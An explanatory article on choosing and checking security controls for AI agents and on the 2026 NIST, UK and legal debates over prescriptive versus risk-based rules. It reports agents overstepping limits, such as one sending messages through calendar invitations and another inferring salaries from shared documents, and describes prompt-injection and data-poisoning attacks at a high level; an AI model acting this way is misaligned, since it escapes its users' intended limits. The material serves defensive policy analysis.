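# Risk-based and prescriptive security controls for AI: choosing safeguards by context and checking that they work

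## What security controls do and why AI systems complicate them

A security control, also called a safeguard or mitigation, is a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a security risk. Examples include passwords, encryption, backups, staff training and limits on who may open a file. Organisations that build or use AI systems need controls against both attacks on those systems and damaging actions by the systems themselves.

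Governments, standards bodies and industry groups write rules about the controls an organisation must have. Some rules name specific controls, while others state a goal or require a documented process and let the organisation choose the controls. A risk-based approach matches the choice and strength of controls to the likelihood and impact of harm in a given setting.

### The basic vocabulary

An online retailer might use an AI assistant to handle customer email. The assistant reads each message, looks up the order, drafts a reply and can issue refunds. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given.

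The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US federal agencies, keeps a glossary of the terms such a retailer would need. Its *threat* entry defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or other people through a system, for example by unauthorised access to information or its destruction. A fraudster who emails the assistant to get a refund for an order that never existed is a threat. So is a fault that takes the assistant offline, since the definition does not require an attacker. InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, reproduces NIST's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit. The retailer's vulnerability is that the assistant may follow instructions in a customer's message.

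NIST's *risk* entry defines risk as typically a function of an event's impact, or how much harm it would do, and the likelihood that it occurs. NIST does not fix the function, but the simplest version multiplies the two. Suppose the retailer expects 20 successful frauds a year at £200 each, a yearly loss of £4,000. A filter that stops half of the hostile emails reduces the likelihood, cutting the expected loss to £2,000. Without the filter, a £50 cap on refunds that the assistant can issue on its own reduces the impact, cutting the expected loss to £1,000. With both controls, the retailer expects ten frauds at £50 each, a loss of £500. This is the residual risk, which NIST's *residual risk* entry defines as the portion that remains after the organisation has applied its security measures.

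The calculation holds only if fraudsters carry on as before. A fraudster who learns about the cap can send four emails instead of one and collect the original £200, so the accuracy of a residual risk estimate depends on correctly predicting how attackers will respond.

Security specialists usually classify harm by which of three properties of information it affects: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security defines confidentiality as keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. The retailer's assistant would breach confidentiality if it sent one customer's address to another, integrity if it changed the delivery address on an order at a stranger's request, and availability if it got stuck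 in a loop while customers waited. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, which assigns controls to federal systems, defines security controls by their purpose, which is to protect these three properties and manage the associated risk.

The three properties developed around stored information, and applying them to AI agents means interpreting them more broadly. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions through tools such as email, databases or a command line. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues at the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University count unwanted emails and payments as failures of integrity. They also count tasks done badly because someone influenced the agent, such as buying from one vendor when another sells the same quality for less.

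### The main threats to AI systems

An AI system has the weaknesses of ordinary software. Li and colleagues cite a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects AI models to local files and messaging apps. The flaw let an attacker run code on the user's machine after a single click. The attack did not involve the model's behaviour, so the relevant defence was ordinary software security. Five further threats arise from the way people build and use AI models.

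- Indirect prompt injection is the placing of hostile instructions in content that an AI system reads while doing its task. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.
- Data poisoning is the insertion of crafted examples into the data from which a model learns, so that it learns behaviour the attacker wants. In its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST (2025) describes attackers who buy web domains that a published training set points to and replace the pages with their own.
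- Extraction of training data means querying a model until it reproduces text from its training, which may include email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. Attackers who already know part of the text tend to get more of the rest.
- Theft of model weights is the copying of the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and NIST also reports that researchers recovered some details of commercial models' internals merely by sending them queries.
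- Compromised tools and components are parts from outside suppliers that an attacker has altered or built to do harm. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, points out in a comment to NIST that a tool both runs code and returns text straight into the model's working context, so a bad one can attack by either route. The operator of a remotely hosted tool can also change its behaviour after a customer has approved it.

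Anthropic based its account of threats to agents on its own research and simulated attacks rather than on observed incidents, so its comment is better evidence of what attackers could do than of how often they do it.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Much of computer security depends on keeping instructions separate from data. In SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it instead of treating it as data. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the user's text as a command.

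NIST describes the flaw behind prompt injection as similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C agrees that they are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A language model receives its developer's instructions and a customer's email as one stream of text, with no separate slot where the email would be safe. The model only predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from that stream.

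Developers try to recreate the separation by marking which text comes from the developer, which from the user and which from outside, and by training the model to give the developer's text priority. Li and colleagues regard this as worthwhile but unreliable, since the marks are in the same sequence as the rest of the text and the boundary remains "a learned convention rather than a hard security guarantee". A model trained this way may still follow instructions in a sufficiently persuasive email.

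David C therefore suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The worst case to plan for is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. On this view, the retailer should assume that anyone who can email it might operate its refund tool. Prompt injection remains a residual risk however many filters the retailer adds. If the business cannot tolerate that risk, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

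### Behaviour that varies between runs

Conventional software mostly follows steps that a developer wrote, so a tester who gives it the same input under the same conditions can usually expect the same result. A language model commonly picks each token by a weighted random draw, so it can refuse a refund request one day and grant an identical request the next. Li and colleagues add that an agent chooses its steps as it goes, which makes it harder to list everything the system might do or to prove that it will never take a particular action.

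A single passed test is therefore weak evidence of security. If a hostile email succeeds 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends it 100 times has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The attacker can also reword the email. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because there are unlimited ways to rephrase an attack.

Controls outside the model avoid most of these problems. If the retailer writes the £50 refund cap into the payment software, the cap holds on every run, whatever the model produces. But many existing controls also relied on human users being slow and cautious. Li and colleagues observe that desktop systems give people broad privileges on the assumption that most of them mean well, that audits and real-world consequences deter many of the rest, and that people act fairly slowly. An agent can use the same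 privileges much faster than a person can.

### Harm within the permissions given

An agent can also do damage when nobody has attacked it. Anthropic's comment describes a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the past month and all emails from a particular person. The user wants to delete only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. Suppose the mailbox holds 900 emails from the past month and 300 from that person, with 40 in both groups. The agent would delete 1,160 emails instead of the 40 the user intended.

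The agent had permission to delete mail, and it was trying to do what the user asked. The user's wording arguably favours the agent's reading, but whether the deletion was a mistake depends on what the user meant. An access control can check whether an account may delete messages, but not whether these were the messages the user wanted deleted.

The workarounds in Anthropic's other cases are more inventive. One agent without email access sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another, barred from the personnel system, works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. In both cases, the agent's permissions allow something the user never intended.

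Anthropic argues that the standard US definition of a security incident fits such cases badly, because it centres on events that jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". The argument is persuasive for the salaries, since the agent was entitled to read every document it used, but seems weaker for the deleted mail. The U.S. Code defines integrity to include guarding against improper destruction, and a second branch of its incident definition covers violations of security or acceptable-use policies without mentioning lawful authority. A company could record the deletion as an incident under that branch if its policy forbids bulk deletion without confirmation, but would find this harder if it had no such policy.

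NIST had already named the problem in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the January notice that Anthropic was answering. The notice lists three kinds of risk: attacks through hostile data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. Anthropic identifies a gap in the published definitions and guidance. That gap matters to anyone drafting a rule, because a duty that begins "in the event of an attack" would not apply to the 1,160 emails.

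### Three ways to write the same requirement

Suppose a regulator wants organisations to be able to investigate an incident that involves an AI assistant. It could write a prescriptive rule, which names the control to be used, often with a number or a deadline:

> The operator shall log every model input, model output and tool call, and shall keep the logs for 180 days.

The contents of that log roughly follow David C's advice on monitoring. An inspector would check that the log exists, is complete and goes back far enough.

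An outcome-based rule states the result to be reached and leaves the means open:

> Within 72 hours of discovering an incident, the operator shall be able to establish what the assistant read, what it did and whom it affected.

This rule also contains a number, but the number applies to the result, not to any particular control. To check compliance, the inspector would probably have to stage an incident and time the investigation.

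A management-based rule requires a process and fixes neither the control nor the result:

> The operator shall assess each year how its AI systems could cause or suffer an incident, record what evidence an investigator would need, and adopt a written plan for collecting it.

Here the inspector reads the assessment and the plan. The retailer could comply whether it logs everything or only refunds, as long as it did the assessment properly and followed its plan. The best wording depends partly on how much the regulator knows about the technology.

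### Why "risk-based" and "prescriptive" are not opposites

People often set risk-based rules against prescriptive ones, as if a drafter had to pick a side. The two words answer different questions. "Risk-based" describes what determines how much protection a system needs, and "prescriptive" describes who picks the control. Rules for the retailer's logs could combine the answers in four ways:

| | The rule-writer picks the control | The organisation picks the control |
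|---|---|---|
| Same protection for every system | Every AI system keeps logs for 180 days. | Every operator can reconstruct an incident within 72 hours, by any means. |
| Protection rises with risk | An assistant that only drafts replies keeps logs for 30 days; one that issues refunds keeps them for a year. | Each operator decides what to record in proportion to the harm its system could do, and documents why. |

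The lower left cell is already normal practice in US government security. The U.S. Code requires agencies to provide protections "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a breach would cause, which makes the risk-based principle law. To put it into effect, NIST published three security baselines in 2020, for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Each baseline is a fixed minimum set of controls chosen by NIST, and the impact of a failure decides which one applies. Agencies must implement the baseline and then tailor it by adding, removing or adjusting controls to suit the particular system, so they also have some choice over the controls.

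In its comment, Anthropic argues that a coding assistant confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot affect other systems, needs less protection than an agent that can change live business systems. It also urges NIST to favour measurement and information-sharing over prescriptive technical mandates. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this second view because such mandates could bind its products. A regulator could accept the first view and reject the second by grouping agents according to what they can reach and prescribing controls for each group.

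## Deciding how specific a security rule should be

A regulator that has grouped AI systems by risk still has to decide how detailed to make the rules for each group. Whether a rule is prescriptive, outcome-based or management-based, somebody has to work out what adequate security means for a given system. The wording of the rule largely determines who does that work, when and how many times.

### How often the question comes up

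In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow treated the choice between rules and standards as a matter of cost. For Kaplow, a rule, such as a speed limit, settles what the law requires before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves part of that for an inspector or judge to settle afterwards. Standards in this sense are open-ended legal duties, unlike the technical standards that bodies such as NIST publish, which can be as specific as any rule.

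A rule takes more work to write than a standard because the regulator has to research the answer in advance. But under a standard, every firm has to work out what "reasonable" means in its own case, often with paid advice, and an inspector then has to work it out again. Rules therefore make most sense for situations that recur often and in much the same form.

Suppose naming a retention period for AI logs costs a regulator £500,000 more in research than asking for "adequate" logs, and saves each firm £2,000 in advice. The savings cover the extra research cost once 250 firms have used the rule. If changes in technology force the regulator to redo the research every two years, 250 firms must use the rule in each two-year period. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a detailed rule on how they store model weights would be hard to justify by this calculation alone.

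Kaplow also argues that firms may guess what a standard requires when advice is expensive, so a crude rule can produce better behaviour than a subtle standard. He adds that standards become more specific as courts apply them. If a court decides that 30 days of logs was inadequate for a system that moves money, then even though no regulator wrote a rule, later firms have something close to one.

### How alike the firms are, and whether anyone can measure the result

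Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lazer added two more factors in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003): how similar the regulated firms are and how easily the regulator can measure the result. If the firms are similar, the regulator can require one control that suits nearly all of them. If the result is easy to measure, the regulator can set a target, such as a limit on factory chimney emissions, and let dissimilar firms meet it in their own ways. Where firms differ and the result is hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer see a role for management-based rules. Food safety rules are a standard example. They require processors to identify where contamination could enter their own production lines and write controls for those points.

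Security results are unusually hard to measure. Suppose one retailer has a 1% chance of a serious breach each year and another has a 5% chance. After a year, there is about a 94% chance that neither has had a breach (0.99 × 0.95), so their records look the same even though one was five times as likely to have one. A firm may also have had a breach without noticing.

A regulator can measure a substitute for security, such as how often a set of test attacks succeeds, but firms may then prepare for the test. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, writing software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese observes that outcome-based rules are popular but the arguments for them remain largely theoretical, since few researchers have tested how well such rules perform.

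Management-based rules avoid the measurement problem, but both the firm and the regulator need skilled people. Any inspector can check whether a log goes back 180 days, but only one who could analyse the threats to an AI agent can judge whether a firm has done so properly. Coglianese and Colton Crum nevertheless recommend the management-based approach for AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), arguing that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed requirements.

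That seems right for AI systems as a whole but too general for individual controls. For the email assistant from the previous section, administrators need to log in with more than a password, as they do at almost every firm, and this need has changed little in years. The best way to keep hostile emails from steering the model, however, varies by product and is still a research problem. A drafter could sensibly write one law that names the login control but requires a documented process for dealing with hostile emails.

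### The case for naming controls

Prescriptive rules are easy to check and hard to dispute. A small firm without a security team can follow a list, and a customer can ask whether it has. The list also keeps competitors from undercutting careful firms by skipping the same expense.

Critics of prescriptive rules often object that lists of required controls go out of date and that firms end up satisfying the list instead of reducing the risk. Password rules show both problems. For years, organisations made staff change their passwords every 60 or 90 days, and many people chose weak passwords and altered one character each time. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017, but the payment-card industry's rules kept requiring a change every 90 days in many cases.

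Requiring a person to approve every action an AI agent takes may already be a similar example. Anthropic warns that users who face hundreds of approval requests in a session get into the habit of clicking through them. In its research on Claude Code, a programming agent, experienced users let the agent proceed without approval about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in oversight from approving actions in advance to intervening. The data fit that interpretation but don't show whether the interruptions caught the dangerous actions. They do suggest that an inspector who found a recorded approval for every action would learn little about whether anyone had thought about those actions.

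How quickly a prescriptive rule becomes outdated depends on what it specifies. A rule requiring a particular approval screen might last a year or two, but a rule that an agent's credentials must expire unless someone renews them could last much longer, because it does not depend on how the model works or what the screen looks like. Drafters can also let firms substitute an equivalent control, as the payment-card rules do, but someone then has to judge whether it is equivalent, so the rule saves less work.

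### The case for leaving the choice open

The best argument for flexibility is that AI deployments differ. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the think tank CNAS, lists ten factors that determine an agent's risk, including the trustworthiness of its inputs, whether its memory persists, what it is permitted to do and whether its actions are reversible, and concludes that there is no universal configuration. Even if each factor had only two settings, there would be 1,024 combinations. An internal coding agent that takes requests from trusted employees has little in common with a customer-facing agent that reads email and the open web, though both may run on the same model.

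However, a rule can apply to a single factor instead of every combination of factors. For example, it can require human authorisation for irreversible actions regardless of the other nine factors. The variety of combinations is a bigger problem for rules that specify a whole design.

A more serious problem with flexibility is that the firm choosing the control pays for it but may bear only part of the losses it prevents. Suppose a safeguard costs a retailer £3,000 a year and prevents £4,000 in losses, £1,000 of them the retailer's and £3,000 its customers'. The safeguard is worth having, but a retailer that honestly assesses only its own risk will reject it. A less honest retailer can also understate the likelihood of attack, and an inspector will struggle to prove the estimate wrong.

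Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, the Future of Life Institute's submission to NIST, argues that self-assessment is insufficient and that people with no commercial interest in a deployment should identify its risks. This would do more to correct biased estimates than to clarify vague duties, because an independent assessor still needs to know how much remaining risk the regulator will tolerate, and a rule that requires "appropriate" security does not specify this.

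### The 2026 debate over AI agents

Respondents on both sides made these arguments in their comments on NIST's January 2026 request for information on agent security. NIST intended to use the responses for voluntary guidelines, not a binding rule. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported more than 930 comments. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted just over 80 as substantive. Technology companies and their associations had the most reason to comment and the staff to do it, so the number of comments on each side is poor evidence of which side is right.

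Most trade associations wanted voluntary guidance that would not dictate designs. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, asked the government to define required safety outcomes instead of telling industry how to build agents. TechNet, another technology association, warned that rigid mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone had identified the best ones, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Two banking associations asked for guidance that did not favour a particular technology.

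Anthropic argued more concretely that when one agent hands a task to another, it is still unclear which permissions the second should inherit, or whether it may pass them to a third. Companies are trying different architectures, and Anthropic said a mandate now would choose one before the results are known. It also pointed to the Model Context Protocol, its method for connecting models to outside tools, which it released in late 2024. The protocol was widely adopted within months, and Anthropic gave it to the Linux Foundation less than a year later, which is faster than formal standards bodies usually work.

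This is a good reason not to prescribe how agents should delegate to each other, but it is weaker support for the outcome-based rules that CCIA wants. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving, and CCIA says current methods of evaluating agents are in their infancy. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, a regulator that cannot measure an outcome should hesitate to regulate by it. CCIA and TechNet both cite aviation as a success for performance-based rules, but aviation authorities have an extensive record of accidents and near misses to work from. Mallah also cites aviation, but to argue for mandatory incident reporting and independent investigation.

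Other respondents wanted minimum requirements. In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, asks NIST to set minimum engineering requirements for what an agent has authority to do, how it calls tools, how operators control changes to it and how they contain it when it fails. Federal agencies would then make compliance a condition of purchase. FDD wants designers to start from the outcomes an organisation cannot accept, trace how an agent could cause them and remove those routes.

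Mallah proposes more specific controls. Permissions should expire by default, agents should need a person's approval to create more agents beyond a set cap, and logs should reveal any tampering. Mallah's approach to federal procurement is both prescriptive and risk-based, because it would impose minimum requirements while matching the intensity of assessment to an agent's autonomy, authority, possible impact and surroundings.

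FDD supports its call for urgency with a security firm's review of ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to AI agents. The firm found 824 malicious add-ons among roughly 10,700, or about 8%. The figure shows that attackers were active in one lightly supervised marketplace, but not how many users installed the add-ons or whether the proposed requirements would have stopped them.

The two sides disagree less about the controls themselves than about whether to make them compulsory, how soon, and in how much detail. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most commonly recommended combination was least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), isolation from other systems and monitoring while it runs. CCIA itself wants minimum permissions and human confirmation for consequential actions. In NIST's official overview of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*,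 Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that basic cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting to agents. Even a named control such as least privilege leaves a firm to decide how much access a task needs.

#### What small developers want

ACT (2026), a trade association for small software companies, warned against guidance that assumes every company has the resources of the largest firms. A compliance cost of £20,000 is 4% of revenue for a company that earns £500,000 a year and 0.002% for one that earns £1 billion. ACT cited news reports that the cost of US defence cybersecurity certification had led some small suppliers to consider leaving the industry.

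ACT still wanted practical templates, clarity about what counts as acceptable, and a baseline most developers could meet, with stronger expectations for higher-risk uses. A short prescriptive list is compatible with these requests. A long list, or a flexible duty that only a firm with specialist staff can document, would probably hurt ACT's members most.

#### How voluntary standards become binding

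Making a standard voluntary may protect small firms less than it appears to. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, government buyers to copy it into contracts, and insurers to use it when deciding whom to cover. Firms would then be formally free to ignore the standard but under pressure to follow it. This prediction about how institutions are likely to behave isn't based on a count of cases, but it matches Kaplow's account of how open-ended duties harden.

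It also gives NIST a reason to consider competition before publishing anything. Several companies want their method of identifying agents to become the foundation for everyone else's, and the winner could gain a lasting advantage. Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think one company could currently dictate the whole framework, because the filings come from firms at many layers of the market. They worry about the choice of a single architecture within one layer.

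#### EFF's proposals after the 2026 breaches

In September, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that often opposes broad technology regulation, responded to reports of security breaches involving major US AI companies. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) urged legislators to focus on the immediate risks those breaches had demonstrated. They argued that stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the best-known case, in which OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI research. They also said new law should close gaps in existing law and stop AI companies from taking unreasonable risks with the public's security.

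In November, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) extended the criticism to a series of breaches that occurred while companies tested advanced AI on internet-connected systems. The affected sites included the Australian healthcare system's. The developers did not detect most of the breaches until long afterwards because they had not monitored the tests adequately.

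EFF's argument weakens the claim that it is too early to name any controls for AI, since the missing precautions were old and well known. It also weakens the case for relying on market incentives, which Anthropic had described in March as broadly aligned with better security. But public incidents are not a random sample, and it is easier to see afterwards which precaution would have helped. To learn how much sandboxing and monitoring reduce breaches, researchers would also need to know how many companies used both and were breached anyway. EFF's position is also not fully prescriptive, because "unreasonable risks" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, though a court could start by checking for sandboxing and monitoring.

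### The UK consultation

The UK government faced the same choice in 2024, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a voluntary code of practice for AI security. DSIT planned to take the code to the standards body ETSI as the basis for a global standard. Its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who addressed the overall plan, 80% agreed with it, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know.

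The 80% figure is weak evidence of how specific people wanted the code to be, because respondents were approving a two-step process and some opposed it because they wanted mandatory requirements immediately. A separate question asked whether the code contained enough detail to improve security. Of the 107 respondents who answered, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT wrongly describes the 45% as a majority. Even among respondents who said yes and explained why, the most common request was for more detail and guidance.

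DSIT decided not to add more detailed provisions to the code because it did not want the code to be prescriptive. Instead, it published a separate implementation guide, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. This is a reasonable compromise if courts and buyers do not treat the guide as the normal way to comply. If they do, the guide will become partly prescriptive, which DSIT wanted to avoid.

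The trade association techUK objected that the draft was too prescriptive for a code of practice. In techUK's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), members said that a code should contain recommendations, but this one contained requirements, which made it a standard. They also thought it lacked the detail and practical advice a standard needs. Most members who contributed saw no need for a new national code and preferred to apply existing security standards to AI.

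This is partly a dispute over labels, but the label affects what firms expect to happen next. techUK pointed out that too few companies had followed an earlier voluntary code, which led to the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in a process that took about eight years. It asked the government to explain how it would measure adoption of the AI code and decide whether to regulate. That history supports Wallsten and Oh Lam's warning in a different way, because the government itself made the voluntary code binding.

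People chose whether to respond to the consultation, and 68% of responses came from organisations. Some trade bodies spoke for hundreds of members but counted as one response each. The percentages therefore cannot be taken to represent the views of the UK's AI industry.

### The study that counted 136 security concerns

For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers read three AI frameworks line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) and the AI and data protection toolkit of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). They recorded 136 "security concerns", places where following the text as written could compromise security, and concluded that AI frameworks need more prescriptive controls.

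The researchers gave each concern a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two to get a risk score. From these scores they built four measures:

- The Risk Severity Index is the average risk score. It came to 10.54 for the NIST framework, 10.10 for the ICO toolkit and 9.21 for ALTAI, out of a possible 20.
- The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is the share of a framework's total risk score that comes from one type of flaw, such as an ambiguous term or an under-defined process.
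- The Attack Vector Potential Index combines those shares with the proportion of concerns that each type of flaw accounts for.
- The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage is the proportion of concerns rated high or extremely high risk.

The last measure has the most misleading name. The study reports a gap of 69.23% for the NIST framework and describes this as the proportion of identified risks that the framework leaves unaddressed. But the study defines the gap as the proportion of concerns that the raters considered serious, so a framework with only one concern would have a gap of 100% if the raters considered it serious.

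The reported gaps also disagree with the study's counts of concerns at each risk level. (One of its tables swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI, so the figures below follow the detailed discussion of each framework.)

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Gap calculated from these counts | Gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
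| ICO | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

The researchers may have used different cut-offs for the two sets of figures. But on the counts, the three frameworks are almost level, and the ICO toolkit no longer appears to perform poorly. Elsewhere the study gives NIST's gap as 56.41%.

Two of the other measures have problems in how they are calculated. The study reports an average root-cause score of 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for the other two frameworks, and interprets the difference as a sign of ALTAI's weakness. But each framework's root-cause scores are shares that add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of flaw types. ALTAI's concerns fall under three types and those of the other frameworks under four, so the averages are 1/3 and 1/4 whatever else the frameworks contain.

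The attack index mostly measures how concentrated a framework's concerns are in a few types of flaw. Squaring each type's share of the concerns and adding the results reproduces the reported values of 0.51 for ALTAI, 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for ICO. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns are of one type. A framework with a single trivial concern would score 1, the maximum.

The underlying audit is more useful than the indices. The researchers agreed closely about which passages were concerns, with reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the examples would trouble anyone applying the text. The NIST framework leaves "acceptable limits" undefined, and the ICO toolkit recommends but does not require mapping how data moves through a system. An organisation that adopted these documents as its security programme would still have large parts of the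 work to do. The researchers acknowledge, though, that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were meant to protect rights and promote trustworthy AI, with security as a side issue.

The audit is weak evidence for prescription. Under-defined processes account for 60 of the 136 concerns and ambiguous specifications for another 33, so about two-thirds of the total are places where the text leaves something open. Flexible frameworks will always do badly in an audit that counts openness as a flaw. The researchers also assumed perfect implementation and did not compare breaches at organisations using flexible and prescriptive frameworks. They adapted their method from an earlier audit by Rock Stevens and colleagues (2020), which found 148 issues in US rules for tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid. Those rules are considerably more prescriptive, so naming specific controls evidently does not prevent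 a high count.

Four industry experts also checked a selection of the findings, mainly the more serious ones, and rejected some because competent practitioners could handle the open wording safely. The researchers had judged a recommendation to consult a data protection officer too vague to enforce, but after talking to the experts they accepted that it would be enforceable if firms documented the consultation. Both results fit Coglianese's emphasis on skill. The second also suggests a less burdensome alternative to prescription, since a regulator can sometimes make an open duty enforceable by specifying the evidence a firm must keep.

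### Lessons from older cybersecurity rules

Regulators have moved in both directions on ordinary cybersecurity, which offers a partial test of these arguments.

#### US pipelines: from named measures to outcomes

In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines until then. In July 2021, it ordered the operators of the most critical pipelines to adopt specific measures by fixed deadlines.

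Operators complained that some of the measures suited office computers better than industrial equipment, where installing an update or restarting a machine can interrupt the flow of fuel. In July 2022, TSA rewrote the directive to set goals, such as separating networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if attackers get into the office systems. Each operator proposes its own measures in a plan. Once TSA approves the plan, the operator must follow it and test whether it works. TSA calls this performance-based, although the approved plan makes it partly management-based. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule along similar lines for pipelines and railways.

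The episode is good evidence that prescriptive rules written in a hurry can fit an industry badly. It also raises a concern about whether TSA has the skill to judge a different plan for each operator, as it now must. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that TSA's pipeline security branch had fallen to a single full-time post in 2014.

It is much harder to establish whether the change made pipelines safer. The directives covered only operators that TSA considered critical, and these operators had money, government attention and a recent scare. They all switched to the new rules at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The prescriptive version lasted a year, and the controls that operators installed under it may partly explain any later results.

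#### US health data: the trouble with "addressable" safeguards

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wants to move the other way. Its 2003 security rule for electronic health records allows tailoring by dividing many safeguards into "required" and "addressable". An organisation must assess whether an addressable safeguard, such as encryption of stored data, is reasonable and appropriate for it. If so, it must adopt the safeguard. If not, it must record why and adopt an equivalent where that is reasonable.

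In a proposal published on 6 January 2025, HHS said that some organisations were treating "addressable" as if it meant optional. It proposed to abolish the addressable category and make all the safeguards mandatory, with limited exceptions. The new rule would require encryption, multi-factor authentication (logging in with more than a password), vulnerability scans every six months and penetration tests every year. HHS estimated that this would cost about $9 billion in the first year. Its 2025 regulatory agenda set a target of May 2026 for a final rule, but agencies often miss such targets. The addressable category remains in force until a final rule replaces it, so organisations should check the current text before relying on either version.

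The strongest evidence for the change comes from HHS's audits in 2016 and 2017. Only 14% of the healthcare organisations and insurers audited, and 17% of their contractors, had substantially met the duty to analyse their risks. A flexible rule depends on that analysis, so firms that do it badly can in effect do less. HHS excluded organisations it was already investigating, so the results probably overstate compliance across the sector. However, the auditors mainly examined documents, so some firms may have had better security than they had documented.

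Breach reports are less helpful. The number of large reported breaches roughly doubled between 2018 and 2023, but attackers changed their methods in those years while the rule stayed the same. Organisations also generally don't have to report the loss of properly encrypted data, so the reports over-represent unencrypted data, and a simple count cannot show how much protection encryption gave.

#### Cyber Essentials: a short list that seems to work

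The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, is almost entirely prescriptive. It requires five kinds of technical control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user access and protection against malicious software. A firm can certify by answering a questionnaire that an assessor reviews, or go on to Cyber Essentials Plus, which includes hands-on testing. The scheme is voluntary for most firms, but some government contracts require it.

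In *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (2019), Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University tested the five controls against 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. They worked out what would happen in networks modelled on those of real small businesses, and found that networks with the controls wholly or partly resisted nearly all of the attacks. This result applies to properly installed controls and to the common attacks that the scheme was designed to stop. The study did not measure how well certified firms maintain the controls between assessments.

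The most quoted evidence is the UK government's report that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate, which could explain some or all of the difference. If careful firms made 8 claims per 10,000 policies, careless firms made 100, and only the careful firms certified, a worthless certificate would appear to cut claims by 92%. Certified firms may also differ from others in size and industry, and some small firms receive insurance automatically with their certificate, so a few may not think to claim on it.

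A government-commissioned evaluation in 2024 found that about four in five certified users were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. These organisations had chosen to pay for the certificate or needed it to win work, and their confidence is weaker evidence than the claims data.

The laboratory test and the claims data together make it likely that the scheme reduces ordinary attacks, though probably by less than 92%. A list should also work here under Kaplow's analysis, because the same attacks hit thousands of similar small firms and the basic defences have changed slowly. This evidence supports a similar list for the ordinary software around an AI agent, but it has little bearing on prompt injection, for which no comparable set of proven defences exists. To get a better estimate, the government could phase in the contract requirement for one randomly chosen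 group of suppliers at a time and compare the groups' insurance claims before the last group has to certify.

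## Reading what current AI security rules require

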